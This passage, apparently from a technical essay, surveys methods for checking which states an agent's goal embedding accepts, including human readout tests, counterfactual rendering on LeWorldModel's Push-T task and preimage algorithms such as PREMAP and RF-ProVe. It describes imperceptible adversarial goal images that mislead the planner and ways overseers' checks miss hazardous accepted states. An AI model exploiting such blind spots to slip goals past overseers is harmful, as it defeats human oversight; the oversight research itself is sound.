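The method works for any direction in a network's space, so an overseer could adapt it to a goal score based on similarity to g. A low value would indicate that the readout is unlikely to help anyone. A high value would be less informative, because the standard version of the method also takes its new photographs from the extremes. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a measure of whether a set of examples contains several distinct meanings. This measure could help an overseer notice a second kind of accepted state, but only if at least one example showed it.

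For language models, the viewer is often another language model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two common versions of the test. In simulation scoring, the model reads a description of a feature and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to a text. In detection scoring, which made evaluation about 150 times cheaper, it only has to identify the texts that activate the feature. But *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that shortcuts in the test data can raise scores even when the description doesn't help. AI viewers, like human ones, therefore also need to be tested without a useful explanation.

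### Judging goals and rules

Some experiments test more directly how people reason about an agent's goal. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants saw the starting and final arrangements of five blocks and judged which of two actions an agent had taken first. In other trials, they saw the first action and judged which of two final arrangements was the goal. Participants had to connect a displayed goal with behaviour, but not work out which other arrangements would also have met that goal.

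Viewers can also share the same mistake. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), users read explanations of an agent's decisions and picked its goal from a list. With one explanation method, SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, users most often thought an agent trained to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Asking more people and taking the most common answer would not have corrected this.

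In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested something closer to judging a whole accepted set. They gave 62 participants a starting position in a simulated game of capture the flag and a rule that a team's plans had to obey. Participants had to decide whether the rule was valid, meaning that at least one plan could obey it and every plan that did would win.

Participants chose among three possible answers and were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Translating the rule from logical symbols into English made no significant difference. Participants usually recognized valid rules, but when a rule allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that some people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. People familiar with formal logic did better overall, but were about as confident when wrong as when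 right.

An overseer who sees a picture of the box on shelf 3 could similarly stop after finding one harmless state that fits the goal. The overseer would also have less information, because Siu and colleagues' participants had the complete rule rather than a few examples of what it allowed. But pictures of a storeroom are easier to understand than logical rules about a game, so the error rates may not apply to overseers.

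### A direct test for goal readouts

None of these experiments showed people a readout of a goal embedding and asked which states the goal accepts. Researchers could run such an experiment with any agent whose encoder and scoring formula they have. They would set a threshold on the goal score, show each participant a readout, and then show several new scenes one at a time. For each scene, the participant would say whether the goal accepts it and rate their confidence. The goal accepts a scene if its score passes the threshold. Participants shouldn't know how many scenes are acceptable, or they could work out some answers by elimination.

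The choice of scenes matters most. If accepted scenes all resemble the readout and rejected ones don't, participants can succeed by matching pictures. The test should therefore include accepted and rejected scenes of both sorts. Suppose that the readout consists of frames from the log with the gap, all with the box on shelf 3 and the robot beside it:

| New scene | Looks like the readout? | Accepted at a threshold of 0? |
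|---|---|---|
| Box on shelf 3, robot beside it on a different square | Yes | Yes |
| Box on shelf 4, robot beside shelf 3 | Yes | No |
| Box on shelf 3, robot on square 88 | No | Yes |
| Box on shelf 9, robot across the room | No | No |

Some scenes should also fall just above the threshold and others just below it. The researchers could add floor plans that show the door to test what participants understand about the camera. The correct answer would be the same whether the door was open or shut.

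As with captions, overall accuracy would be misleading if the goal rejected most of the scenes. In a test with equal numbers of randomly drawn accepted and rejected storeroom images, a participant who thinks the robot must also be beside the shelf would average only 52.5%. Researchers should separately report the accepted states that participants miss, since the overseer would not expect them.

Participants might also guess that a storeroom goal concerns a box, so a comparison group should answer without a readout. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an explanation's usefulness as

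P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

If participants are right 75% of the time with a decoded picture and 70% without one, the picture raises accuracy by 5 percentage points. Other groups could see the nearest frames, an optimized image or a caption for the same goals, to test which readout helps most.

Even if people do well on the test, the goal may accept a kind of state that the test left out. Researchers could still measure whether people look for such states by asking, after the individual scenes, "Could the robot meet this goal while blocking the fire exit?" Siu and colleagues' results suggest that many people would say no too readily. To reduce a similar bias, they recommend showing people several rules and asking which one is valid. Researchers could likewise show participants readouts of several goals and ask which goal rules out a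 blocked exit.

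## Changing one thing in a scene and measuring the goal score

An overseer with a simulator can learn which states satisfy a goal without looking at a picture of the goal. They render a scene, compute its goal score, change one thing, render it again and compare the scores. In the storeroom, moving the robot to square 88 would leave the score unchanged, while moving the box off shelf 3 would lower it.

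A series of such renders traces the accepted set along one direction, such as the robot's position, and locates the point where the score crosses a threshold. This works even if g is a prediction or an average that matches no photograph, because any rendered scene has a score against g. If g is the embedding of a known scene s, and s′ is the same scene with one thing changed, the score of s′ under squared distance is

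−‖E(o(s′)) − E(o(s))‖².

The distance the embedding moves therefore determines whether the changed scene still satisfies the goal. Researchers have measured this distance in working planners, so the results apply directly to goal scores, but all the planners ran in simple simulations.

### LeWorldModel and Push-T

Most of the measurements come from one planner. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder and a world model together on recorded images and actions, without rewards. The encoder turns an image into 192 numbers, and the world model learns to predict the next embedding. A second training term keeps the embeddings spread out, because the encoder could otherwise make prediction trivial by giving every image the same embedding.

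The agent plans towards the embedding g of a goal image, searching much as the V-JEPA 2 planner does. The goal score is −‖ẑ − g‖², where ẑ is the predicted embedding at the end of a sequence.

In the Push-T task, the agent is a blue disc that pushes a grey T-shaped block around a flat surface. The goal image is usually the frame 25 steps after the starting point in a recorded episode. An attempt succeeds if the agent and the block both end up within about 9 pixels of their goal positions, in an image 224 pixels wide, and the block's angle is within 20° of the goal's. This test uses the true positions, so it is separate from the goal score.

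### Details that the score hardly weighs

Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, tested whether distances between LeWorldModel's embeddings reflect differences between scenes. They ranked 1.12 million pairs of Push-T images twice, once by embedding distance and once by the true difference in the agent's position and the block's position and angle. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

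The embedding did contain this information. A linear formula fitted to its 192 numbers explained between 87% and 97% of the variance in each quantity. DINO-WM, a planner that uses the frozen features of DINOv2, had a higher rank correlation of 0.70, although a linear formula recovered the same quantities slightly less well on average.

Hu and colleagues prove that a quantity can have almost no effect on the distances between embeddings even when a linear formula recovers it perfectly. The formula can scale up a weak signal, but the distance is computed without that scaling. They define a direction's metric leverage as its average contribution to the squared distance between two random scenes, and show that it equals twice the variance of the embeddings in that direction.

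Suppose a new storeroom encoder outputs two numbers, the box's shelf and the robot's square divided by 100. If the box and the robot are equally likely to be anywhere, the metric leverage is 16.5 for the shelf and 0.17 for the square. A photograph of the box on shelf 3 and the robot on square 12 gives g = (3, 0.12). A decoder can learn to multiply the second number by 100, so it draws the robot on the right square. But at a threshold of −0.8, the robot can be on any square and the scene still meets the goal, because even moving the robot to square 100 lowers the score by just 0.88² ≈ 0.77. Moving the box by one shelf lowers the score by 1, which is enough to miss the threshold.

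The picture is accurate, and the embedding contains the robot's square, but an overseer would be wrong to conclude that the goal requires square 12. The decoder that Maes and colleagues fitted to LeWorldModel for viewing could mislead people in the same way.

### Training the distances to follow the scene

Hu and colleagues' remedy, called SCALE, adds a term to LeWorldModel's training. At each step it takes 4,096 pairs of images, half from within the same short clip and half from different episodes. For each pair it computes the squared distance x between the embeddings and the squared difference y between the true states, and adds a penalty proportional to

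1 − correlation(x, y).

SCALE needs the true states only during training. Afterwards, the agent plans from images exactly as before.

They also trained a control version that used the same true states to make the state easy to read from the embedding, with no training objective for distances. The success rates below are averages over five search budgets, some of them very small.

| Task | Rank correlation: original / SCALE / control | Success: original / SCALE / control |
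|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 / 0.77 / 0.18 | 63.9% / 68.3% / 69.1% |
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | 0.18 / 0.53 / 0.17 | 78.8% / 81.4% / 80.0% |
| Cube (a robot arm moves a cube) | 0.00 / 0.56 / 0.03 | 64.3% / 70.8% / 68.4% |
| Two-Room (navigation) | 0.41 / 0.77 / 0.41 | 82.5% / 92.7% / 83.3% |
| PointMaze (navigation) | 0.52 / 0.80 / 0.52 | 80.9% / 83.4% / 78.7% |

SCALE beat the original on every task, and again with a second search procedure, by 0.3 to 11.7 points. But on Push-T the control did at least as well as SCALE, even though its distances followed the true state only slightly better than the original's did. A low correlation over all pairs of scenes is therefore not what limits planning on Push-T.

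Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, argue that distances only have to separate states close to the goal. In a cube-stacking task, a linear readout of LeWorldModel's embedding misplaced the robot's hand by a median of 3.2 cm, more than the 2 cm the success test allowed. They trained the encoder to make the quantities in each task's success test readable, and Push-T success rose from 91.5% to 95.0%. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, also trained embeddings to match measured physical states. They reached 98% on Push-T, compared with a published 96% for LeWorldModel, but the test had only 50 problems, so the gap is one problem.

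These methods can change which states count as matching a goal photograph, and the designers decide which quantities to include. If the storeroom's designers gave SCALE only the box's shelf, training would push the goal score to depend on which shelf the box is on. If they added the robot's square, the goal might restrict the robot's position more than the user wants.

### Moving the block by one pixel

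In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied the same planner. They re-rendered 4,000 Push-T scenes, changing only the agent's position, the block's position or the block's angle. For scale, the median distance between the embeddings of two unrelated scenes is 19.7.

Moving the block by one pixel moved the embedding by 0.82 on average, and moving the agent by one pixel moved it by 0.28. With a distance limit of 0.5, a one-pixel shift of the agent would therefore still satisfy a typical goal, but a one-pixel shift of the block would not.

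They also copied single features from one scene into another. Copying the block's position and angle reproduced 99% of the average squared distance between the two scenes. The position alone reproduced 90%, and the angle alone 61%. Copying the agent's position reproduced 44%. The shares for the block and the agent would add up to 100% if the two objects moved the embedding independently, but they add up to 143%, so the block's 99% doesn't mean the agent accounts for only 1%.

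The shares probably overlap because the distance levels off, so once one object has moved a long way, moving the other can't add much. Moving the block 16 pixels takes the embedding 59% of the way to the typical distance between unrelated scenes, and 32 pixels takes it 88% of the way.

An overseer can't extrapolate from a one-pixel shift either, and so has to render the whole series of positions. The embedding changes direction as the block moves farther. After the block has moved 32 pixels, the cosine between the embedding's displacement and the direction it moves under a tiny initial shift is only 0.28.

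The measurements are also evidence against using a simple mask on the goal embedding, like the one Hafner and colleagues proposed for Director. Bhosikar and colleagues needed 52 of about 101 active directions to capture 90% of the embedding's response to the block, and those 52 also captured 60% of its response to the agent. Giving the other directions zero weight would therefore leave a goal that still depends on the agent.

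### Near the goal and far from it

Hu and colleagues concluded that the state of the scene can barely influence embedding distance, while Bhosikar and colleagues found that the block's pose dominates it. Both sets of measurements can be right because they mostly cover different ranges of block displacement. The block's positions in two randomly chosen Push-T scenes are typically about 50 pixels apart, where embedding distance has already levelled off, so ranking such pairs mostly compares small differences in embedding distance.

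Bhosikar and colleagues confirmed this by splitting 6.3 million pairs according to how much the scenes differed. The rank correlation was 0.16 over all pairs, close to Hu and colleagues' figure. It was 0.41 among the closest 5% and 0.57 among the closest 0.1%, but 0.11 among the remaining 95%. The goal score therefore tracks the block well near the goal, where the planner makes its final adjustments, and poorly elsewhere. This may also be why Hu and colleagues' control version planned well on Push-T despite its low overall correlation. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* describes a similar pattern with a different encoder, whose raw distances often guide the planner well near the goal but can mislead it elsewhere.

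The set of accepted scenes therefore depends heavily on the threshold. A strict threshold accepts only scenes with the block close to its goal pose. A threshold of 17.3 accepts a typical block shift of 32 pixels, and a slightly higher one of 19.7 accepts about half of all unrelated scenes.

The set of states that count as reaching a goal can even have a gap in the middle. Singh rendered recorded positions in Two-Room, where an agent moves between two rooms joined by a door, and compared distances on the floor with distances between embeddings. The embedding distance averaged 20.7 for positions 100 to 120 units apart, but only 19.9 for positions 150 to 300 units apart. If any embedding distance below 20.3 counted as reaching the goal, a typical position 200 units away would count and a typical one 110 units away would not. The agent's position could be read almost perfectly from the same embeddings.

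Singh found this reversal in the weights that LeWorldModel's creators released and in one reproduction. In two other trained versions, the distance kept rising.

Singh also replaced the squared distance with a learned time-based distance like LEXA's, leaving the reproduction's encoder and world model unchanged. Success on distant goals rose from 26% to 98%. The learned distance was 24% larger across the wall between the rooms than over the same distance within a room, while the squared distance was 4% smaller. As with LEXA's two scores, the same goal photograph picks out different states depending on the score.

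### Goal images that look the same

Bhosikar and colleagues also altered goal images in ways people can't see, tailoring the changes to the encoder. The changes shifted each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range and cut Push-T success from 87% to 32% over 300 attempts. Random noise of up to twice that size had almost no effect, with success at 88%.

Two images that look alike to a person can therefore be different goals. The noise images that match a goal embedding show that images can also be the same goal while looking nothing alike. An overseer who checks only the user's photograph could approve a goal that accepts scenes quite different from the one in the photograph.

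The overseer can check for this by noting where the agent and the block appear in the goal image, rendering that scene and comparing its embedding with g. For ordinary Push-T images, the squared distance between the image and a fresh render of the same state had a median of 0.34. Moving the block by about 17 pixels raised it to 278. Misreading the block's position by one pixel would add only about 0.7, so a large distance would be a clear warning.

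Bhosikar and colleagues trained a small network on ordinary renders to read the block's position from an embedding. For most of the altered images, the network's output was closer to the false position than to the one in the picture. A decoded picture of g might therefore show where the agent will push the block when the goal image does not.

### The list of things to change

The method needs a simulator that can reproduce what the agent's camera sees, and a list of things to vary. For a range of simulated tasks, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) provides both. Researchers can change colours, sizes, shapes, backgrounds and lighting, as well as physical properties such as mass and friction.

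Colour belongs on the list even though users rarely care about it. In the platform's tests, changing the background colour cut LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T from 50.8% to 6.0%, and changing the block's colour cut it to 22.0%. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) found a similarly large drop when they recoloured objects, but success fell much less for planners built on frozen, pretrained image features.

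Both experiments measured success rather than the goal score, and an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to that score. For example, every planner Nazirjonov and colleagues tested did badly when they changed an object's shape, which also changes how the object moves when pushed. To learn whether a repainted block satisfies a goal, an overseer has to score the repainted scene against that goal.

Testing combinations of factors requires many more renders. With 20 factors and ten settings for each, changing one factor at a time takes about 200 renders, while testing every pair takes 19,000. But some problems appear only in certain combinations. An encoder might encode the robot's square only when the box is on a low shelf, and an overseer who moved the robot only with the box on a high shelf would wrongly conclude that the robot's position never affects the goal score.

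A more serious weakness is that the method can't test a factor that nobody has listed. Bhosikar and colleagues found one by accident in Reacher, where the goal images specified the pattern of the chequered floor as well as the position of the arm above it. Their renderer drew the floor pattern in a slightly different place from the recorded images. With the arm in the same position, this shift moved the embedding by 223 in squared distance, more than the 193 for an arm movement of 23°. When they used these renders as goal images, success fell from 56% to 27%.

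They found the problem by rendering recorded scenes with nothing changed and comparing the embeddings with those of the original images. Any overseer can start with this check. A large gap shows that the encoder responds to something the simulator gets wrong, but it doesn't show what that is. The check also can't reveal a factor that the simulator reproduces correctly and nobody thinks to vary, such as a sign above the fire exit.

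Changing something outside the camera's view, such as the storeroom door, never affects a single image's score. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a related audit for encoders that track a history of observations. The audit measures how well the embeddings separate interventions that have different consequences but produce similar images. Across five types of world model, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.94 with planning success, but it requires labelled outcomes.

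## Computing the whole accepted set

Rendering scenes one at a time leaves gaps between them, however carefully an overseer picks them. Some algorithms avoid this by reasoning about a whole region of inputs at once. Given a network and a set of outputs, they look for the preimage, which is the set of all inputs that the network maps to those outputs. If the outputs are all the embeddings that score at least t against g, their preimage under the encoder E is the set of all images that the goal accepts. Researchers have computed or closely approximated preimages for small networks, but the image encoders in current agents are far too large for these methods.

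### Describing a goal with linear conditions

Most preimage algorithms need linear inequalities to describe the set of outputs. One simple rule for accepting observations fits this directly. Suppose that a goal accepts an observation o when every number in its embedding is within ε of the corresponding number in g:

gᵢ − ε ≤ Eᵢ(o) ≤ gᵢ + ε for every i.

These embeddings form a box centred on g. LeWorldModel's embeddings have 192 numbers, so the box takes 384 inequalities, two for each number. A dot-product score takes only one, E(o) · g ≥ t.

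Euclidean distance and cosine similarity give curved sets. The embeddings within a distance r of g form a ball. An overseer can enclose the ball in a box that extends r from g along each axis, or fit a box inside it that extends r/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. With 192 dimensions, the inner box is about 14 times narrower than the outer one, so the two can accept very different images. A positive threshold on cosine similarity gives a cone around the direction of g. If the encoder scales every embedding to length 1, the cosine becomes a dot product, but the algorithm then has to handle the nonlinear scaling.

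It is often better to treat the scoring formula as extra layers of the network, so that the network outputs the score and the only condition is that the score reaches t. This is exact for the absolute differences that V-JEPA 2 adds up, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), where ReLU(a), a standard building block of networks, is a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. Squares and square roots need approximate bounds.

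### Bound, split and repeat

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, describe an algorithm for ReLU networks. In outline, it works like this:

1. Take a bounded region of inputs and find a range, from l to u, for the number h that enters each ReLU.
2. Enclose each ReLU between straight lines. If l ≥ 0, the output is h, and if u ≤ 0, it is 0. Otherwise, the output lies between αh and u(h − l)/(u − l), where α can be any number from 0 to 1.
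3. Combine these lines, layer by layer, into linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output.
4. Keep the inputs for which the bounds prove that every condition holds, and discard those for which the bounds prove that one fails.
5. Split the region and repeat. Smaller regions have narrower ranges and therefore tighter bounds.

A network with one uncertain ReLU is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that a box stands on a shelf 2 metres long, x metres from the left end, and that the encoder computes

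E(x) = x − 2 · ReLU(x − 1).

The output rises from 0 at the left end to 1 in the middle, then falls back to 0 at the right end. A photograph of the box at 0.5 metres gives g = 0.5. With ε = 0.3, the goal accepts embeddings from 0.2 to 0.8.

Over the whole shelf, x − 1 ranges from −1 to 1. The upper line for the ReLU is x/2, and the lower lines for α = 0 and α = 1 are 0 and x − 1. Substituting these into the formula for E shows that E(x) is at least 0 and at most the smaller of x and 2 − x. The lower bound never reaches 0.2, so the algorithm can't keep any part of the shelf yet. The upper bound is below 0.2 near both ends, so the algorithm can discard those parts.

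We now split the shelf at 1.2 metres. To the right of the split, the ReLU is always on, so E(x) = 2 − x exactly, and the goal accepts positions from 1.2 to 1.8 metres. To the left, the line x/6 bounds the ReLU from above, so 2x/3 ≤ E(x) ≤ x. This proves that the goal accepts every position from 0.3 to 0.8 metres. A second split at 1 metre, where the ReLU switches on, makes the bounds exact.

| Step | Proved to be accepted | Not yet ruled out |
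|---|---|---|
| Whole shelf | Nothing | 0.2–1.8 m |
| After splitting at 1.2 m | 0.3–0.8 m and 1.2–1.8 m | 0.2–1.8 m |
| After also splitting at 1 m | 0.2–0.8 m and 1.2–1.8 m | 0.2–0.8 m and 1.2–1.8 m |

The encoder gives mirror-image positions the same embedding, so the goal accepts the box at 1.5 metres as well as at 0.5. An optimizer that started near the left end would find only the position in the photograph.

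### Which claims each approximation supports

The middle column of the table lists under-approximations, which contain only accepted inputs but may miss some. The last column lists over-approximations, which contain every accepted input but may include rejected ones.

An overseer needs an under-approximation to show that a goal allows something. If the under-approximation contains an image of the robot blocking the fire exit, the goal accepts that image. Showing that the goal rules out blocking the exit requires an over-approximation that contains no image of the robot doing so. In the shelf example, the first pass proves that the goal rejects a box less than 0.2 metres from either end. Proving that it accepts the box at 1.5 metres takes one split, and proving that it rejects the box in the middle takes two.

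Claims about shares of the input space work similarly. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) explains that an over-approximation can't prove that at least 90% of inputs meet a condition, because some of the inputs it contains may not meet it. An under-approximation can prove this. To prove that at most 10% of inputs meet the condition, the overseer needs an over-approximation.

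An overseer who is only searching for hazards may not need either guarantee. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train networks that mark out safe states for controllers, including that of a small racing car. During training, they look for regions where a network wrongly labels states as safe. These regions can include some correctly labelled states, because the researchers check each sampled state before using it. Missing a region would be worse, since the errors in it would remain. Similarly, the overseer can check a false candidate for a blocked exit with one run of the encoder, while missing a region could leave the hazard undetected. Clement and colleagues use the regions only to guide training, and rely on a separate formal proof for the final guarantee.

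### What the algorithms can handle

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) introduced INVPROP, which computes over-approximations. In one test, a network with two inputs and layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons controlled a moving object, and the task was to find the states that would lead to a collision ten steps later. INVPROP's over-approximation had 1.46 times the volume of the true set and took 18 seconds to compute. An earlier method's over-approximation had about 4,000 times the true volume and took 43 seconds.

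The same paper applies INVPROP to an object detector with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs, but only to help check whether small changes to an image could alter the detector's output. This is much easier than computing a whole preimage.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the true preimage PREMAP's under-approximations covered. In every row below except the last, the preimage is the set of inputs for which a controller chooses a particular action. In the last row, it is the set of altered versions of one handwritten digit that a network still classifies correctly.

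| Network | Inputs that vary | Hidden neurons | Pieces | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings, exact method from 2020 | 3 | 21 | 131 | 100% | 6,363 s |
| Aircraft collision warnings, PREMAP | 3 | 21 | 15 | 91% | 11 s |
| Balancing a pole, PREMAP | 4 | 2 × 64 | 66 | 76% | 31 s |
| Landing a spacecraft, PREMAP | 8 | 2 × 64 | 97 | 75% | 76 s |
| Flying in formation, PREMAP | 8 | 2 × 256 | 677 | 75% | 590 s |
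| Digit image, each pixel changed by at most 0.09, PREMAP | 784 | 6 × 100 | 563 | 75% | 366 s |

The digit result covers only images close to one original. When the researchers let an 8 × 7 patch in the corner take any brightness, PREMAP covered only 21% of the accepted images after 677 seconds.

In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) made PREMAP faster, mainly by choosing better places to split and skipping unnecessary computation. They tested it on 32 × 32 pixel photographs of traffic signs, letting a patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels take any colours and keeping the rest fixed, so between 27 and 108 numbers varied. With a ten-minute limit, the new version reached 90% coverage in 70% of trials on a convolutional network, compared with 36% for the original. Both versions give a proof for each piece but estimate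 the coverage from random samples. The new version can also give a confidence interval for the coverage.

The encoders in 2026 agents are much larger. The one in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* takes images with 150,528 pixel values, about 1,400 times as many as in the largest patch. It outputs 327,680 numbers, so describing a box around a goal embedding would require 655,360 inequalities, compared with between one and eight for the controllers in the table. LeWorldModel's embedding is far smaller, but its images are just as large. Many of these encoders are also transformers, which Björklund and colleagues leave for future work.

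### Why exact answers are so expensive

A ReLU network is linear wherever the same ReLUs are on, and exact methods work through these linear pieces one by one. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ on–off patterns, although many may never occur. This limit is about two million for 21 ReLUs. The first layer of Björklund and colleagues' convolutional network has 28,800 ReLUs, so its limit has 8,670 digits.

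Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting the inputs for which a network violates a given property is #P-complete. Problems in the class #P ask how many solutions exist. Ordinary verification, which asks only whether at least one such input exists, is NP-complete (*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Counting is at least as hard, because the count also shows whether any such input exists. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for #P-complete problems, and most researchers believe none exists.

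The same difficulty applies to counting the inputs that a goal accepts, since these are the inputs that violate the property "the goal rejects this input". But the proof concerns the worst case over all networks, and counting can be easy for a particular encoder, such as the storeroom encoder that outputs only the shelf number. The result also does not rule out approximate answers, and Marzari and colleagues propose a randomized method that estimates the count within a probabilistic bound.

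### Giving up certainty

In later work, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, describe the inputs themselves with a method called RF-ProVe:

1. Draw 20,000 random inputs and check which ones the network maps to the desired outputs.
2. Train many small decision trees to predict the answers. Each tree divides the input space into boxes by asking questions such as "is the speed above 0.3?"
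3. Select the boxes in which every sample passed.
4. Draw n new inputs from each selected box that has too few samples, and discard the box if any of them fails.

The method needs the fourth step because a box with few samples may look pure by luck. On the two hardest tasks, skipping this step raised the share of wrongly included inputs from 0.3% to about 3.5%. The method chooses n using the earlier bound for clean random draws. To be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of a box belongs to the preimage, it needs 1,379 samples.

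This confidence level applies to one box at a time. If the method tested 1,000 impure boxes, about one might pass. Doubling the number of samples to about 2,760 per box would give 99.9% confidence in all 1,000 together.

RF-ProVe also has a coverage guarantee, but it weakens quickly as the number of inputs N grows. If the true preimage consists of boxes at least k grid cells wide in every direction, the method recovers at least ((k − 2)/k)ᴺ of its volume with high probability. For k = 20, this lower bound is 81% with two inputs, 43% with eight and less than 0.003% with 100.

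The guarantee also assumes enough random samples to fill every grid cell. With cells 1/32 of the range wide, which matches the depth of the researchers' trees, eight inputs would require more than 10¹⁵ samples. The researchers used 20,000, so the coverage they report comes from testing on fresh samples, not from the theorem.

The method worked well on small controllers. In the formation-flying task, it reached 90% coverage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, and 0.3% of the volume was wrong. PREMAP reached 79% with 1,002 pieces in 656 seconds, but it had a proof for every piece. Neither result could show that a goal rules out blocked exits, because the blocked exits might all lie in the part each method missed.

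*Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) instead replaces the original function with a model whose preimages are easier to compute. Suppose such a model of the goal score is never wrong by more than e. The inputs it accepts at a threshold t then include everything the real goal accepts at t + e, and nothing the real goal rejects at t − e. This gives the overseer both kinds of approximation at once, but only if the limit on the error holds for every possible input, which testing the model on a sample can't establish.

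### Scoring every state

If a simulator has few enough states, a program can score them all. In the storeroom, it would find the 200 states that the goal accepts and could also report that the robot blocks the fire exit in 2 of them.

Enumeration works with any encoder and any scoring formula, because it only runs the encoder forwards. The running time depends on the number of states. A Push-T scene has five variables: the agent's two coordinates, and the block's two coordinates and angle. Moving the objects in steps of 8 pixels and turning the block in steps of 10° gives about 22 million scenes. At 1,000 scenes a second, scoring them would take about six hours.

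But this grid is too coarse for a strict goal. Moving the block by one pixel can be enough to miss the goal, so every accepted scene could fall between two grid points. Steps of 1 pixel and 1° would give about 900 billion scenes, which would take almost 29 years. The program could start with a coarse grid and refine it around the best scores, but it might skip a small accepted region elsewhere.

A preimage algorithm could fill the gaps if the renderer were part of the network. The inputs would then be the scene's five variables instead of 150,528 pixel values. Kotha and colleagues do something similar when they join a controller to the equations of motion. Rendering software isn't usually a neural network, though, so someone would have to train a network to imitate it or find another way to bound its output. The encoder would also be as large as before.

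### A complete answer that nobody can read

In Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska's parking example, the two inputs are a vehicle's coordinates, and three lines and the edges of the parking area bound one piece of the preimage. One of the lines is −3.79x₁ + x₂ + 2.65 = 0. Anyone can draw this piece on paper. If a faster algorithm could compute every camera image that a real encoder accepts, each such line would be replaced by an equation with 150,528 coefficients, and there could be an enormous number of pieces.

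Marzari and colleagues prefer boxes to more general shapes partly because people can read them. A box for a controller might specify a speed between 0.2 and 0.4. They left out image networks because ranges of pixel values don't have this kind of meaning.

Much of the accepted set would also be images that no camera would take, since noise can match a goal as well as a photograph does. Coverage by volume is therefore misleading, because an under-approximation could cover 99% of the accepted images and include no photographs.

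Björklund and colleagues let users give some inputs more weight than others. For a dark photograph, for example, they gave less weight to patches with unusually bright pixels. They also calculate how many equally weighted samples a weighted sample is worth:

(Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each input. If one image in a million had a weight of 1 and the rest had 0, a million random images would be worth about one. Among random pixel patterns, realistic photographs are far rarer than that.

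A list of simulator states is easier to understand because its variables have names. A decision tree trained on all 2,000 storeroom states would need only one test, whether the box is on shelf 3. This description would be short, but it would be exact only for the storeroom as the simulator represents it. Clement and colleagues state this kind of assumption. They prove safety for a network that imitates the controlled system's motion, and their guarantee requires the network to match the true motion throughout the safe region.

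For a goal, the simulator would have to include everything that matters in the storeroom and render it as the camera would. Suppose the real storeroom also has a gas tap, either open or shut, outside the camera's view. The goal then accepts 400 states, but the program still lists 200. If the simulator has no signs, the list will also leave out any state in which a sign meets the goal. Scoring all the simulator's states would not reveal either mistake.
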